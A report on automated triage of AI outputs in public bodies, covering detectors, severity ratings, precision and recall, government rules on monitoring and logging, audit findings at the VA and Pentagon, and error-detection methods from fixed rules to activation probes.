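# Automated alert triage for AI outputs: sending doubtful outputs to human auditors by severity

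## What alert triage for AI outputs is

Alert triage for AI outputs means flagging AI outputs that may be wrong, rating how much harm each would do, and sending the most serious to human reviewers first. Organisations need it once an AI system produces more than their staff can read. This is increasingly true of public bodies, which use AI to draft letters, summarise interviews and prepare decisions. A mistake in any of these can cause someone to lose money or legal standing. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reports that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs blame an automated claims tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

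The field is young. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found no settled best practice or common terms. One workshop participant complained that nobody knew what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Triage is one such plan, and the closest published account of it for AI outputs is *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026), which reduces it to which failures to address first, who should address them, and how urgently.

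### One faulty letter, from detection to correction

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to write to claimants about their payments. The system drafts a letter that states a claimant's weekly payment as a tenth of the right amount.

The letter is an **output**, meaning anything an AI system produces that someone may act on. The term covers more than text. New Zealand's benefits ministry, the Ministry of Social Development (2025), quotes a definition of AI that counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions among its outputs.

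Before the agency sends the letter, it goes through a **detector**, which is any automated check that flags outputs. A detector can be a one-line rule or a second AI model that reads the whole letter. Here it is a rule that compares the amount in the letter with the amount in the payment record. The two don't match, so the letter is an **anomalous output**, meaning that it breaks a rule or departs from what the agency expects. An anomalous letter may still be correct. If the claimant's payment had fallen overnight and the payment record lagged by a day, the same rule would have flagged a correct letter. More worryingly, a letter that wrongly applies last year's income limit can match the payment record, follow the template and read well, and this rule would not flag it.

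The flag creates an **alert**, a record that holds the letter, the rule that fired, the two amounts and the time. The agency then attaches two ratings to it. **Confidence** is the estimated probability that the flagged output is wrong. The **severity score** rates how much harm the output would do if it is wrong. Combining the ratings into one number could give the same rank to a near-certain error that hurts nobody, such as a misspelt street name, and a possible error that would be ruinous, such as a wrongful refusal of disability benefit. Commercial security tools already keep the two separate. Google Threat Intelligence's *DTM Alert Severity Definitions and Examples* describes a service that looks for threats to an organisation, in which a confidence score first removes obvious noise and a severity model then sorts the remaining alerts into high, medium and low.

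For the letter with the missing zero, both ratings are high because the payment record is usually right and a claimant who believed the letter might fall behind on rent. The ratings determine the **alert level**, which sets who reviews the alert and how soon. Google Threat Intelligence suggests investigating high-severity alerts within 24 hours, medium ones within 72 hours and low ones within a month. Governments have begun to ask for similar arrangements. *Statement 37* of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's technical standard for government AI advises agencies to define severity levels, the triggers for each alert level, and who receives the alert.

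At the top alert level, the agency holds the letter and sends it to an auditor the same morning. An **auditor** here is the person who examines an alert and decides whether to keep, correct or withdraw the output. The auditor opens the case file, finds the lost zero, corrects the amount and releases the letter.

Finally, the auditor records that the alert was a real error, a step that a busy office could easily skip. The agency learns from many such records how often each detector is right, and the people who maintain the drafting system learn that it sometimes drops zeros. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends this kind of feedback loop, with a matrix to show which component of the AI system needs repair.

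### Review before an output takes effect, and after

The auditor caught that letter before anyone posted it. Review at that point prevents harm but delays every output the agency holds back. If auditors review an output after it has taken effect, there is no delay, but the agency can only repair the harm by finding the claimant, sending a second letter and perhaps paying arrears. Auditors can then also use evidence that did not exist earlier, such as a complaint from the claimant.

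An agency that produces few outputs can have a person check each one and do without triage. The Department for Education's *Correspondence Drafter*, a pilot in England, uses a language model to draft replies to queries from the public. Staff check each draft in the tool and again after pasting it into an email. The department receives about 1,000 of these queries a month and expects the tool to handle 800 of them.

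The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has used its Insight software at both points. Insight scans the text of disability hearing decisions for policy breaches and internal contradictions. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found in *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) that writers ran it on draft decisions, and analysts at the appeals level ran it on decisions that judges had already issued. A later SSA inventory (2024) describes real-time alerts that let staff fix a problem before the case moves on. Judges and their staff wrote these decisions, so Insight is a precedent for the method rather than an example of checking AI outputs. The agency also ran a **random audit**, meaning human review of outputs chosen by chance, whether or not anything flagged them. The audit covered 1.6% of favourable hearing decisions in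 the 2014 and 2015 fiscal years, before any money was paid.

Organisations that check every AI output during a pilot tend to stop doing so once the tool is in general use. The British interior ministry tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews, and according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The tool entered general use in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the ministry's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) puts the number checked at 203, of which 45 (22%) failed. This rate may not be comparable with the pilot's, because the ministry has not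 published its marking form and the experts may have applied a different standard. A sample this small can be used to estimate how many summaries are bad, but checking it stops only a few of them.

### Flags on outputs and flags on people

Public bodies also run AI systems built to flag people, which can be confused with alert triage for AI outputs because the two share vocabulary. The Department for Work & Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* processes about 25,000 scanned documents a day from the British public and lists senders who may need urgent help, for instance because a letter mentions suicide or domestic violence. Staff then look at the original and decide whether to step in. Fraud scoring works similarly, in that the system flags a claimant and an investigator follows up.

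In both cases the flag is the AI system's output. Alert triage, as this report uses the term, comes after the flag and checks whether it is mistaken. For example, a detector might pick out vulnerability flags that no passage in the letter supports.

False alarms also have different consequences. An auditor loses a few minutes when a detector wrongly flags a sound letter, but an innocent person may face an investigation when a fraud model wrongly flags a claimant. Accuracy figures for one kind of system therefore don't carry over to the other, even when they use the same terms. For example, the Department for Work & Pensions tested its scanner for precision and recall, both explained below, but those figures measure how well the scanner picks out vulnerable people, not how well anyone catches the scanner's own mistakes.

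### Where the method comes from

Much of the method comes from security operations, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Their monitoring tools raise far more alerts than analysts can investigate, so a first tier closes most of them and escalates the rest. Language models now do some of that first-tier work. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the model that makes the final decision is told that an alert it closes may get no further human review. It may therefore close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the alert contains nothing suspicious. Failing to find other signs of attack is not enough. The same asymmetry holds for benefit letters, because a wrongly escalated letter is checked again before it can be sent, while a wrongly cleared one is posted without that check.

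The idea of grading failures by consequence comes from safety engineering. Engineers in aerospace, car-making and medical devices use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a system can fail and rate each one. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E sorts failures into four categories, from catastrophic to negligible. Boston and colleagues combined the two for AI outputs in a method that classifies each failure, assesses its risk, ranks it and then determines the response.

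Alert triage for AI outputs draws on security and engineering, but the auditor's task differs somewhat from both. A security analyst looks for traces of an intruder, and an engineer usually knows what the part was supposed to do. An auditor checking a benefit letter written by an AI has to decide whether it is wrong, which can depend on a point of law or a fact buried in the claimant's file.

### The arithmetic of selection

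The following figures for the benefits agency with the missing zero are invented, and for now they leave out the mistakes that real auditors make.

The agency's AI system drafts 10,000 letters a day, and 100 of them contain an error that matters. The **base rate**, the share of all outputs that are wrong, is 1%. The agency employs ten auditors who can each review 40 letters a day, so its **review capacity** is 400 letters a day. It would need 250 auditors to read every letter. If its ten auditors read 400 letters picked at random, they will come across about 4 of the 100 errors, and the other 96 will go out.

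Now the agency installs a detector. On a typical day it sorts the letters like this:

| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 198 | 268 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,702 | 9,732 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

**Precision** is the share of alerts that turn out to be real errors, here 70 out of 268, or 26%. **Recall** is the share of all real errors that the detector flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The same ten auditors now stop 70 errors a day, up from 4 with random selection, and they read fewer letters. They find an error in roughly one of every four letters they open, compared with one in a hundred before.

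A precision of 26% sounds poor, since nearly three alerts in four are false. Yet the detector wrongly flags only 2% of sound letters (198 of 9,900). The trouble is that sound letters outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of the sound ones is still a bigger pile than most of the wrong ones. In general:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

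where the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the detector flags. With the agency's figures this gives 0.007 ÷ (0.007 + 0.0198), or 26%.

The same detector's precision can change greatly with the base rate of wrong letters. If the drafting system improved until only 10 letters a day were wrong, the detector would flag 7 of those and about 200 sound letters, for a precision of about 3%. If 1,000 letters a day were wrong, precision would rise to 80%, but the detector would raise 880 alerts, more than twice what the auditors could read. An agency that buys a detector because of its precision at another agency may therefore get a very different precision.

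Precision is also easier to measure than recall, because the agency only has to follow up its own alerts, while recall requires knowing about errors that nothing flagged. An SSA study of two flags in the Insight software found that their precision was above 86%, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors the software missed. One employee told the inspectors about a decision with several legal errors in which Insight had found none.

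The practical test of a detector is its recall within a fixed review capacity. *CT0* (2026) applies this test to a cybersecurity model, using about 1.6 million alerts and enough capacity to review a quarter of the queue. The model's ranking kept 6.0% of the alert groups that belonged to real attack events, while ranking the groups by alert count alone kept 42.4%. A random quarter of the queue should have kept roughly 25%, so the model did worse than chance.

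A shorter queue doesn't prove that triage works either. Boston and colleagues tested their triage method on synthetic audit documents and cut 10,453 findings to 243 for human review, but 220 of those 243 came from a quirk of the test simulator. The researchers had also planted 100 errors in the documents, and their monitors fired in the same pattern whether or not an error was present. The AI system under test was misreading most of its documents in the same way every time, which hid anything subtler.

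The invented agency's auditors can review 400 alerts a day and receive 268, so they review them all, and the severity score determines only the order. The number of alerts depends on the detector's **threshold**, the value above which it flags a letter. If the agency lowers the threshold to catch some of the 30 errors the detector misses, the detector will also flag more sound letters. Once there are more than 400 alerts a day, the severity score also determines which flagged letters go unread.

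## What public bodies must monitor, record and report

Before choosing a threshold, the benefits agency must decide which errors matter. A wrong payment or a missing appeal deadline clearly does, but a clumsy sentence probably doesn't. The agency must also decide what to record about each letter, including those no detector flags, and who is responsible for a mistake that gets through. Without these decisions, it can't say what its detectors should look for or count what they missed.

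Governments have begun to write rules for checking AI outputs, but these mostly require general monitoring, such as tracking a system's overall error rate. An agency can do that and still post a letter that its own software has flagged as doubtful. Of the Australian, European and US rules, only the Australian ones mention alert levels, which they recommend but don't require.

### Australia: optional alert levels, compulsory monitoring

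The Digital Transformation Agency covers monitoring in Statements 37 to 39 of its technical standard. The advice on severity levels, triggers and recipients mentioned earlier is Criterion 125, in Statement 37. Its example levels are "major, minor, warning", and a trigger can be a threshold or unusual behaviour. Agencies should also decide which information people need in real time and whether to send alerts by text message or email. Nearby criteria recommend working out what each group of stakeholders needs to know and when, automating alerts, and limiting access to sensitive monitoring data by role.

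Statement 37 uses "should" throughout, while Statement 38, on testing and monitoring, uses "must", so an Australian agency has to monitor its AI system but may choose not to set alert levels. Criterion 125 also lets each agency define "major", and it isn't limited to alerts about individual outputs. An agency whose software texts an engineer when a server runs out of memory has a trigger, a level and a recipient, even if nobody has checked any of the AI's outputs.

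Agencies must test the system periodically after deployment, monitor its error rates, and watch inputs and outputs for misuse, leaks of sensitive information and other harm. They must also make sure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. This last requirement implies that someone can intervene, but it doesn't oblige anyone to review any particular output.

Two of the compulsory criteria require agencies to monitor how well people and the AI system work together, including whether human oversight is effective, and to look for unintended consequences. For the first, according to the standard, watching staff use the system may reveal more than a low-cost survey. The second typically involves giving people a way to contest outcomes, tracing what happens to outputs, and checking whether some groups are missing from the data. The benefits agency, for example, would trace whether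 staff posted a draft letter unchanged, edited it or threw it away. Statement 39 then covers processes for resolving incidents.

### The European Union: human oversight, with later deadlines

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. A list of such systems attached to the Act includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for benefits. A system that only writes up decisions staff have already made may fall outside the list. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A benefits agency that buys its letter-writing system is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both a provider and a deployer.

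Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can notice anomalies, override an output, stop the system and remain aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. They must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

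None of this requires a person to look at any particular letter. The Act requires human review of individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition in public places. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

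Article 72 covers post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life. Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single letter stating the wrong payment would rarely qualify. The provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if someone has died and within two if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Like alert levels, these deadlines depend on severity, but they apply only after the harm has happened.

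Few of these duties bind public bodies yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could run it for nearly three years before the oversight and logging duties apply.

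Articles 72 and 73 of the Act were not postponed, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so the two articles have little to apply to until December 2027. The amending law also dropped a plan for a binding post-market monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers of some systems, including many that providers build on their own general-purpose models, will report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office rather than to a national authority.

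### The United States: periodic review of high-impact AI

US federal agencies are subject to M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. The older version had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety, and M-25-21 merges them into a single "high-impact" category (JD Supra, *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*). *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to a decade of advocacy in civil society, industry and academia.

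Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, two of which bear directly on triage. Agencies must monitor the system continually, with periodic human review, to detect harmful changes in its performance or security. They must also provide human oversight, intervention and accountability in proportion to the risk. The other five cover testing and impact assessment before deployment, training, appeals, and consultation with users and the public.

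Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they complied. According to the National Law Review, an agency must pause or stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum requirements. The agency can grant a waiver, but must report it to OMB and publish it.

M-25-21 requires human review of how the system performs over time. Reading a sample of letters every quarter might satisfy this requirement. None of its seven practices mentions alert levels or requires anyone to check a flagged output before it takes effect.

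What an agency must monitor, record and report also depends on how it classifies its AI. A use is high-impact when a decision or action with serious consequences for people, for instance for their health or safety, rests mainly on the AI's output. The classification applies to each use, so the same tool can be high-impact in one use and not in another. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), gives an example. The inspectors were investigating medical staff's use of Microsoft's Copilot Chat to write clinical notes, and they used the same chatbot to go through interview transcripts and other evidence. They then compared its output with the originals. They judged their own use not to be high-impact, because no decision rested mainly on the AI.

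### Clinical notes that the VA could not trace

The VA gives its medical staff two general-purpose chatbots, Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT, and lets them use both with patient information. Staff paste in clinical details, ask for a draft, and can copy the result into a patient's record. The inspectors began their review in October 2025 and finished gathering evidence in February 2026. They interviewed leaders, read policies and meeting minutes, and examined 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes.

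VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a memorandum issued in January, warned that the VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The inspectors considered this problem urgent enough to publish before their full report, which followed in June. The full report found that the VA could not tag or trace notes written with AI, so if a chatbot turned out to make a particular mistake, nobody could find the affected records. The VA also couldn't measure how widely staff used the chatbots for clinical work, so the inspectors relied on activity in two online discussion groups, the larger of which had 10,997 active users over 90 days.

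The inspectors also searched the VA's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, for any mention of AI and found none. This isn't good evidence that the chatbots were harmless, because the reporting form had no category for AI. The AI lead at the VA's National Center for Patient Safety also told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient without identifying a chatbot's part in it.

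The inspectors didn't check notes for errors, so the review doesn't establish how many were wrong. They relied on a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, which found invented material in AI-written clinical documentation at a rate of 1.5%. Asgari's team judged that 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The VA's rate could be higher or lower, and the department can't easily measure it because it has no way to find the AI-written notes.

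Part of the cause was how the VA classified its tools. It treats its Ambient AI Scribe, a tool on trial that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, which requires safeguards. It didn't classify the chatbots that way, although most of the clinical prompts in the sample were for similar work. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds links to existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record.

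Responsibility was also unclear. Two small teams ran the VA's work on AI in health care through an informal collaboration, and they hadn't coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety before giving staff the chatbots. One AI leader said the official guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level," where each clinician is the only check on each note.

The department fully accepted two of the VA OIG's three recommendations, which were to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots and to build AI risks into its patient safety programmes. It accepted "in principle" the recommendation to define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them. It set April 2027 as the target for all three. It has added patient safety staff to an AI committee and plans to add an AI category to the incident form, though this will help only when the person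 filling in the form realises that AI was involved. The department also promises "transparency mechanisms" for the chatbots in its plan, but does not commit to a label on each note.

### Ten AI uses at the Pentagon

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of whether the Department of Defense follows its own "Responsible AI" policy. The policy relies on a central office for guidance and leaves the military services and defence agencies to carry it out. GAO reviewed uses of AI including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

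EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports on a GAO survey that asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each between June and August 2025. Seven respondents said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three didn't know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they hadn't. Four said none of their system's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI principles.

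GAO cautioned that the ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. The answers were also self-reported, and the monitoring question was about the future. A "yes" might refer to an auditor who reads flagged outputs within the hour or to a dashboard that nobody checks. The three "don't know" answers are more informative, because these people were answering for a particular system and couldn't say whether anyone would monitor its outputs.

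Central oversight was also limited. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. According to EconoTimes, officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council where the services were supposed to settle Responsible AI problems didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it had no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet. GAO recommended that the department write a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed by email, and GAO lists both recommendations as open.

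### A minimum log record

If the VA had kept a record of each AI-written note, it could have traced those notes. The AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A benefits agency has to draw up its own list, and seven fields cover most of the information needed for triage.

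| Field | What it makes possible | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Output identifier | Finding the exact letter when a claimant complains | Connects the record to a named person's case |
| Model version | Finding every letter that a faulty version wrote | Almost none |
| Input | Telling whether the AI misread the case data or the data was wrong | High: a second copy of details such as income and health |
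| Detector results | Calculating each detector's precision and trying new thresholds on old letters | Can reveal the subject of a letter, such as a disability claim |
| Alert level | Checking that urgent alerts reached the right person | Staff may misread a flag on a letter as a mark against the claimant |
| Auditor's decision | Separating real errors from false alarms and showing who approved a letter | Exposes an employee's mistakes |
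| Time | Measuring delays and matching errors to a change in the system | Lets managers time each auditor |

The fields are most useful together. Suppose an auditor finds another letter with a missing zero. The auditor uses the identifier to find the stored letter, and the input shows that the payment record held the right amount, so the AI system made the error. The model version and time show that the agency had installed an update that morning. Staff can then run the payment check on every letter the new version has written and stop those not yet sent. Without the model version, they would have to guess where the problem began.

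The log has to include letters that nothing flagged. A log of alerts alone would omit the 30 faulty letters a day that the agency's detector misses. If a claimant complained about one of those, the agency would have no record of what input the AI system had received or which checks the letter had passed.

Complete logging creates a large store of personal information. At 10,000 letters per working day, six months of logging produces about 1.3 million records. The input field holds most of the sensitive information, so a reasonable compromise is to copy only the details from the claimant's file that the AI system used, such as the payment and its start date. Saving only a link to the file would store less, but the file can change. If a payment falls overnight, an auditor who follows the link a week later will see the new amount and may conclude that a correct letter was wrong.

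*Statement 38* requires Australian agencies to ensure that an authorised user can completely delete any data that went into a model or came out of it. If an agency erases a claimant's letter but not the log, it still holds that person's income in the log's input field. The same statement restricts human review to authorised users, so an auditor who checks housing letters shouldn't be able to browse disability cases. Once the period for complaints and appeals has passed, the agency can delete the inputs and letters but keep daily totals by model version, detector and decision. Those totals are enough to track a detector's precision over the years without identifying any claimant.

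Auditors have a privacy interest too. The agency needs to know who approved a letter in case it causes harm, and it needs decision times to spot alerts that sat too long in the queue. But a manager could use the same two fields to rank auditors by speed, which would reward them for approving letters without reading them. The agency can reduce that risk by replacing names with codes in routine reports and letting only a few people match the codes to names when investigating a particular error.

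## Detecting outputs that may be wrong

The benefits agency's payment check catches a missing zero but passes a letter that wrongly applies last year's income limit, because the payment record contains the same mistake. To catch more mistakes, the agency has to compare its letters with something other than the payment record, such as a legal rule, past letters, other drafts of the same letter, the activity inside the model that wrote it, or a second model's assessment. Each comparison misses different mistakes, and the computation required ranges from almost none to several times what it takes to write the letter.

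### Fixed rules

A fixed rule tests whether a letter meets a condition that staff have written. Software extracts a detail from the letter, compares it with a calculation or a database, and raises an alert if the two don't match. The agency might check that the weekly payment multiplied by the number of weeks equals the arrears, that the appeal deadline falls a month after the decision, and that every refusal explains how to appeal.

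Rules like these cost very little to run, and each alert shows which condition failed, so the auditor knows where to look. Most of the expense is the staff time needed to revise the rules whenever the law changes. The rules catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated.

Citations need more than a format check. Language models sometimes invent sources, and *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with web search still made up 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references in which every part looks right, for instance because the model has attached real surnames from the field to a paper nobody wrote. *CiteAudit* (2026) therefore looks up each reference and compares five fields with the database entry:

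S = title × authors × address × venue × year

Each field counts as 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, so a single mismatch makes S zero and the reference fails. The agency could run the same test on the number, title and date of every regulation its letters cite.

A real citation may still not support the claim. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the errors in US court filings into five types: cases that don't exist, names that belong to a different case, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and real cases that don't support the argument. A lookup can catch an invented case and, if the database holds the full text, an altered quotation. A person or an AI model has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

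### Statistical outliers

An outlier detector looks for letters that differ from past ones. The simplest version uses the **z-score**, which measures how far a value lies from the average:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is the value in the letter, μ is the average of past values and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose one of the agency's benefits averages £200 a week with a standard deviation of £30, and the agency flags any payment with a z-score above 3 or below −3.

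| Letter | Payment stated | Correct payment | z-score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing zero | £20 | £200 | −6 | Yes |
| Large family | £320 | £320 | +4 | Yes |
| Last year's income limit | £212 | £188 | +0.4 | No |

The large family's letter is anomalous but correct. A z-score measures only how unusual a payment is, and people in unusual circumstances receive unusual payments. If payments followed a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them would lie beyond the threshold, so the agency would get around 27 alerts a day even if the AI never made a mistake.

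The payment in the letter with the wrong income limit looks normal because the £24 error is smaller than the ordinary differences between claimants. To catch the error, the agency would have to lower the threshold below 0.4, which would flag about 69% of all letters.

It helps to compare each output with similar cases. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) gives an example from computer security, where a shared server can look suspicious because it connects to many devices that a detector has flagged as malicious, although this is normal for such a server. The paper's method checks whether a pattern is unusual for that kind of machine. Similarly, the agency could compare the £320 payment only with payments to large families. Narrower groups also tend to have smaller standard deviations. Among single claimants with similar incomes, payments might average £188 with a standard deviation of £6, and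 the £212 letter would then have a z-score of 4.

Outlier detection takes little computation, but it needs enough past letters in each group to estimate an average, and most of those letters must be correct. If the AI applies last year's limit to everyone, the wrong payment becomes the average and isn't flagged as an outlier.

### The model's own uncertainty

The agency can also prompt the drafting model to add a confidence score from 0 to 100 to each letter, then flag the letters with low scores. This takes a few extra words and works with any commercial model.

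Some models' stated confidence is more reliable than others'. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the **Brier score**, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random among the four choices and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, and five of the 15 scored worse than the guessing baseline.

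The reliability of stated confidence also varies between tasks, even for the same model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents to read, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, and 83% of them were right. Those scores would have given an auditor little help in finding the 21 wrong answers. Yet in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in research mathematics that it thought it had at least an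 even chance of resolving. It expected to resolve 61.7% of them and resolved 10.3%. The agency therefore has to test stated confidence on its own letters.

Software can also compute uncertainty from the model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Software can average these probabilities over the letter or take the lowest one in the payment amount. This needs no extra run of the model, but many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities. In another method, called P(True), software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability that the model gives to the word "true". The model must then process the whole text a second time.

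These signals work when the model is uncertain. If it has learned last year's income limit thoroughly, it may output that outdated amount with high probability and then confirm it.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Another way to measure hesitation is to have the model write the same letter several times, with some randomness, and see whether the drafts agree. The wording will differ each time, so the software compares what the drafts mean, such as the payment, the date and the decision. **Semantic entropy** summarises the disagreement:

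H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that give answer i. If all eight drafts state the same payment, H is 0. If they split evenly between two payments, H is 0.69. The agency flags letters with a high H.

This method catches guesses, because a guess tends to change from draft to draft. But it takes a lot of computation, since writing eight extra drafts for each of 10,000 daily letters would add 80,000 drafts a day. It also misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

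Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. They scored detectors by **AUROC**, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied, but 0.36–0.54 on repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, which suggests that semantic entropy will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

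The mix of errors also depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026), most errors on a test of popular misconceptions persisted no matter how the researchers worded the question, while errors on a medical test were more random. An outdated income limit is more like a misconception than a guess, so comparing repeated drafts probably wouldn't expose it.

### Probes that read the model's internal activity

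As a language model writes, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. A **probe** is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the answer is right. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations from one layer, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit a formula such as:

probability of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

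where h is the list of activations, averaged over the answer, and w and b are weights learned from the labelled examples. A finished probe adds only one small calculation per answer. Its main costs are the labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which generally means that an agency has to run the model itself.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested whether probes catch mistakes that a model's output doesn't reveal. Three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) read excerpts from companies' financial filings and answered questions that required a calculation, such as a percentage change. About 6,100 questions came from the FinQA dataset and 1,138 from TAT-QA. A program marked an answer correct if it was within 2% of the official one, allowing for differences in units.

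Wang sampled eight further answers to each question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Of the confident answers on FinQA, 15–23% were wrong. Wang then ranked the answers from most to least suspicious and counted how many of the errors a reviewer would find by checking the top 10%, 20% or 30%. Random checking would find 10%, 20% and 30% of the errors. The rankings used P(True), a trained combination of P(True) and three token-probability scores, and two probes, one applied to the model before it began its answer and the other during the answer.

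| Model (FinQA) | Answers reviewed | P(True) | Combined output signals | Probe before answer | Probe during answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 10% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% |
| Qwen3 | 30% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1 | 10% | 21% | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1 | 20% | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1 | 30% | 48% | 51% | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma-2 | 10% | 18% | 21% | 22% | 26% |
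| Gemma-2 | 20% | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% |
| Gemma-2 | 30% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 58% |

The probe that read the model during its answer beat the output signals for Qwen3 and Gemma-2 but only matched them for Llama-3.1. The models differ in how often they give wrong answers with high confidence. Qwen3 gave 82% of its answers with high confidence, including nearly two thirds of its errors, so its output showed little sign of those errors. Llama-3.1 gave only 36% of its answers with high confidence, including about an eighth of its errors. Most of its errors came with low confidence, which the output signals already picked up.

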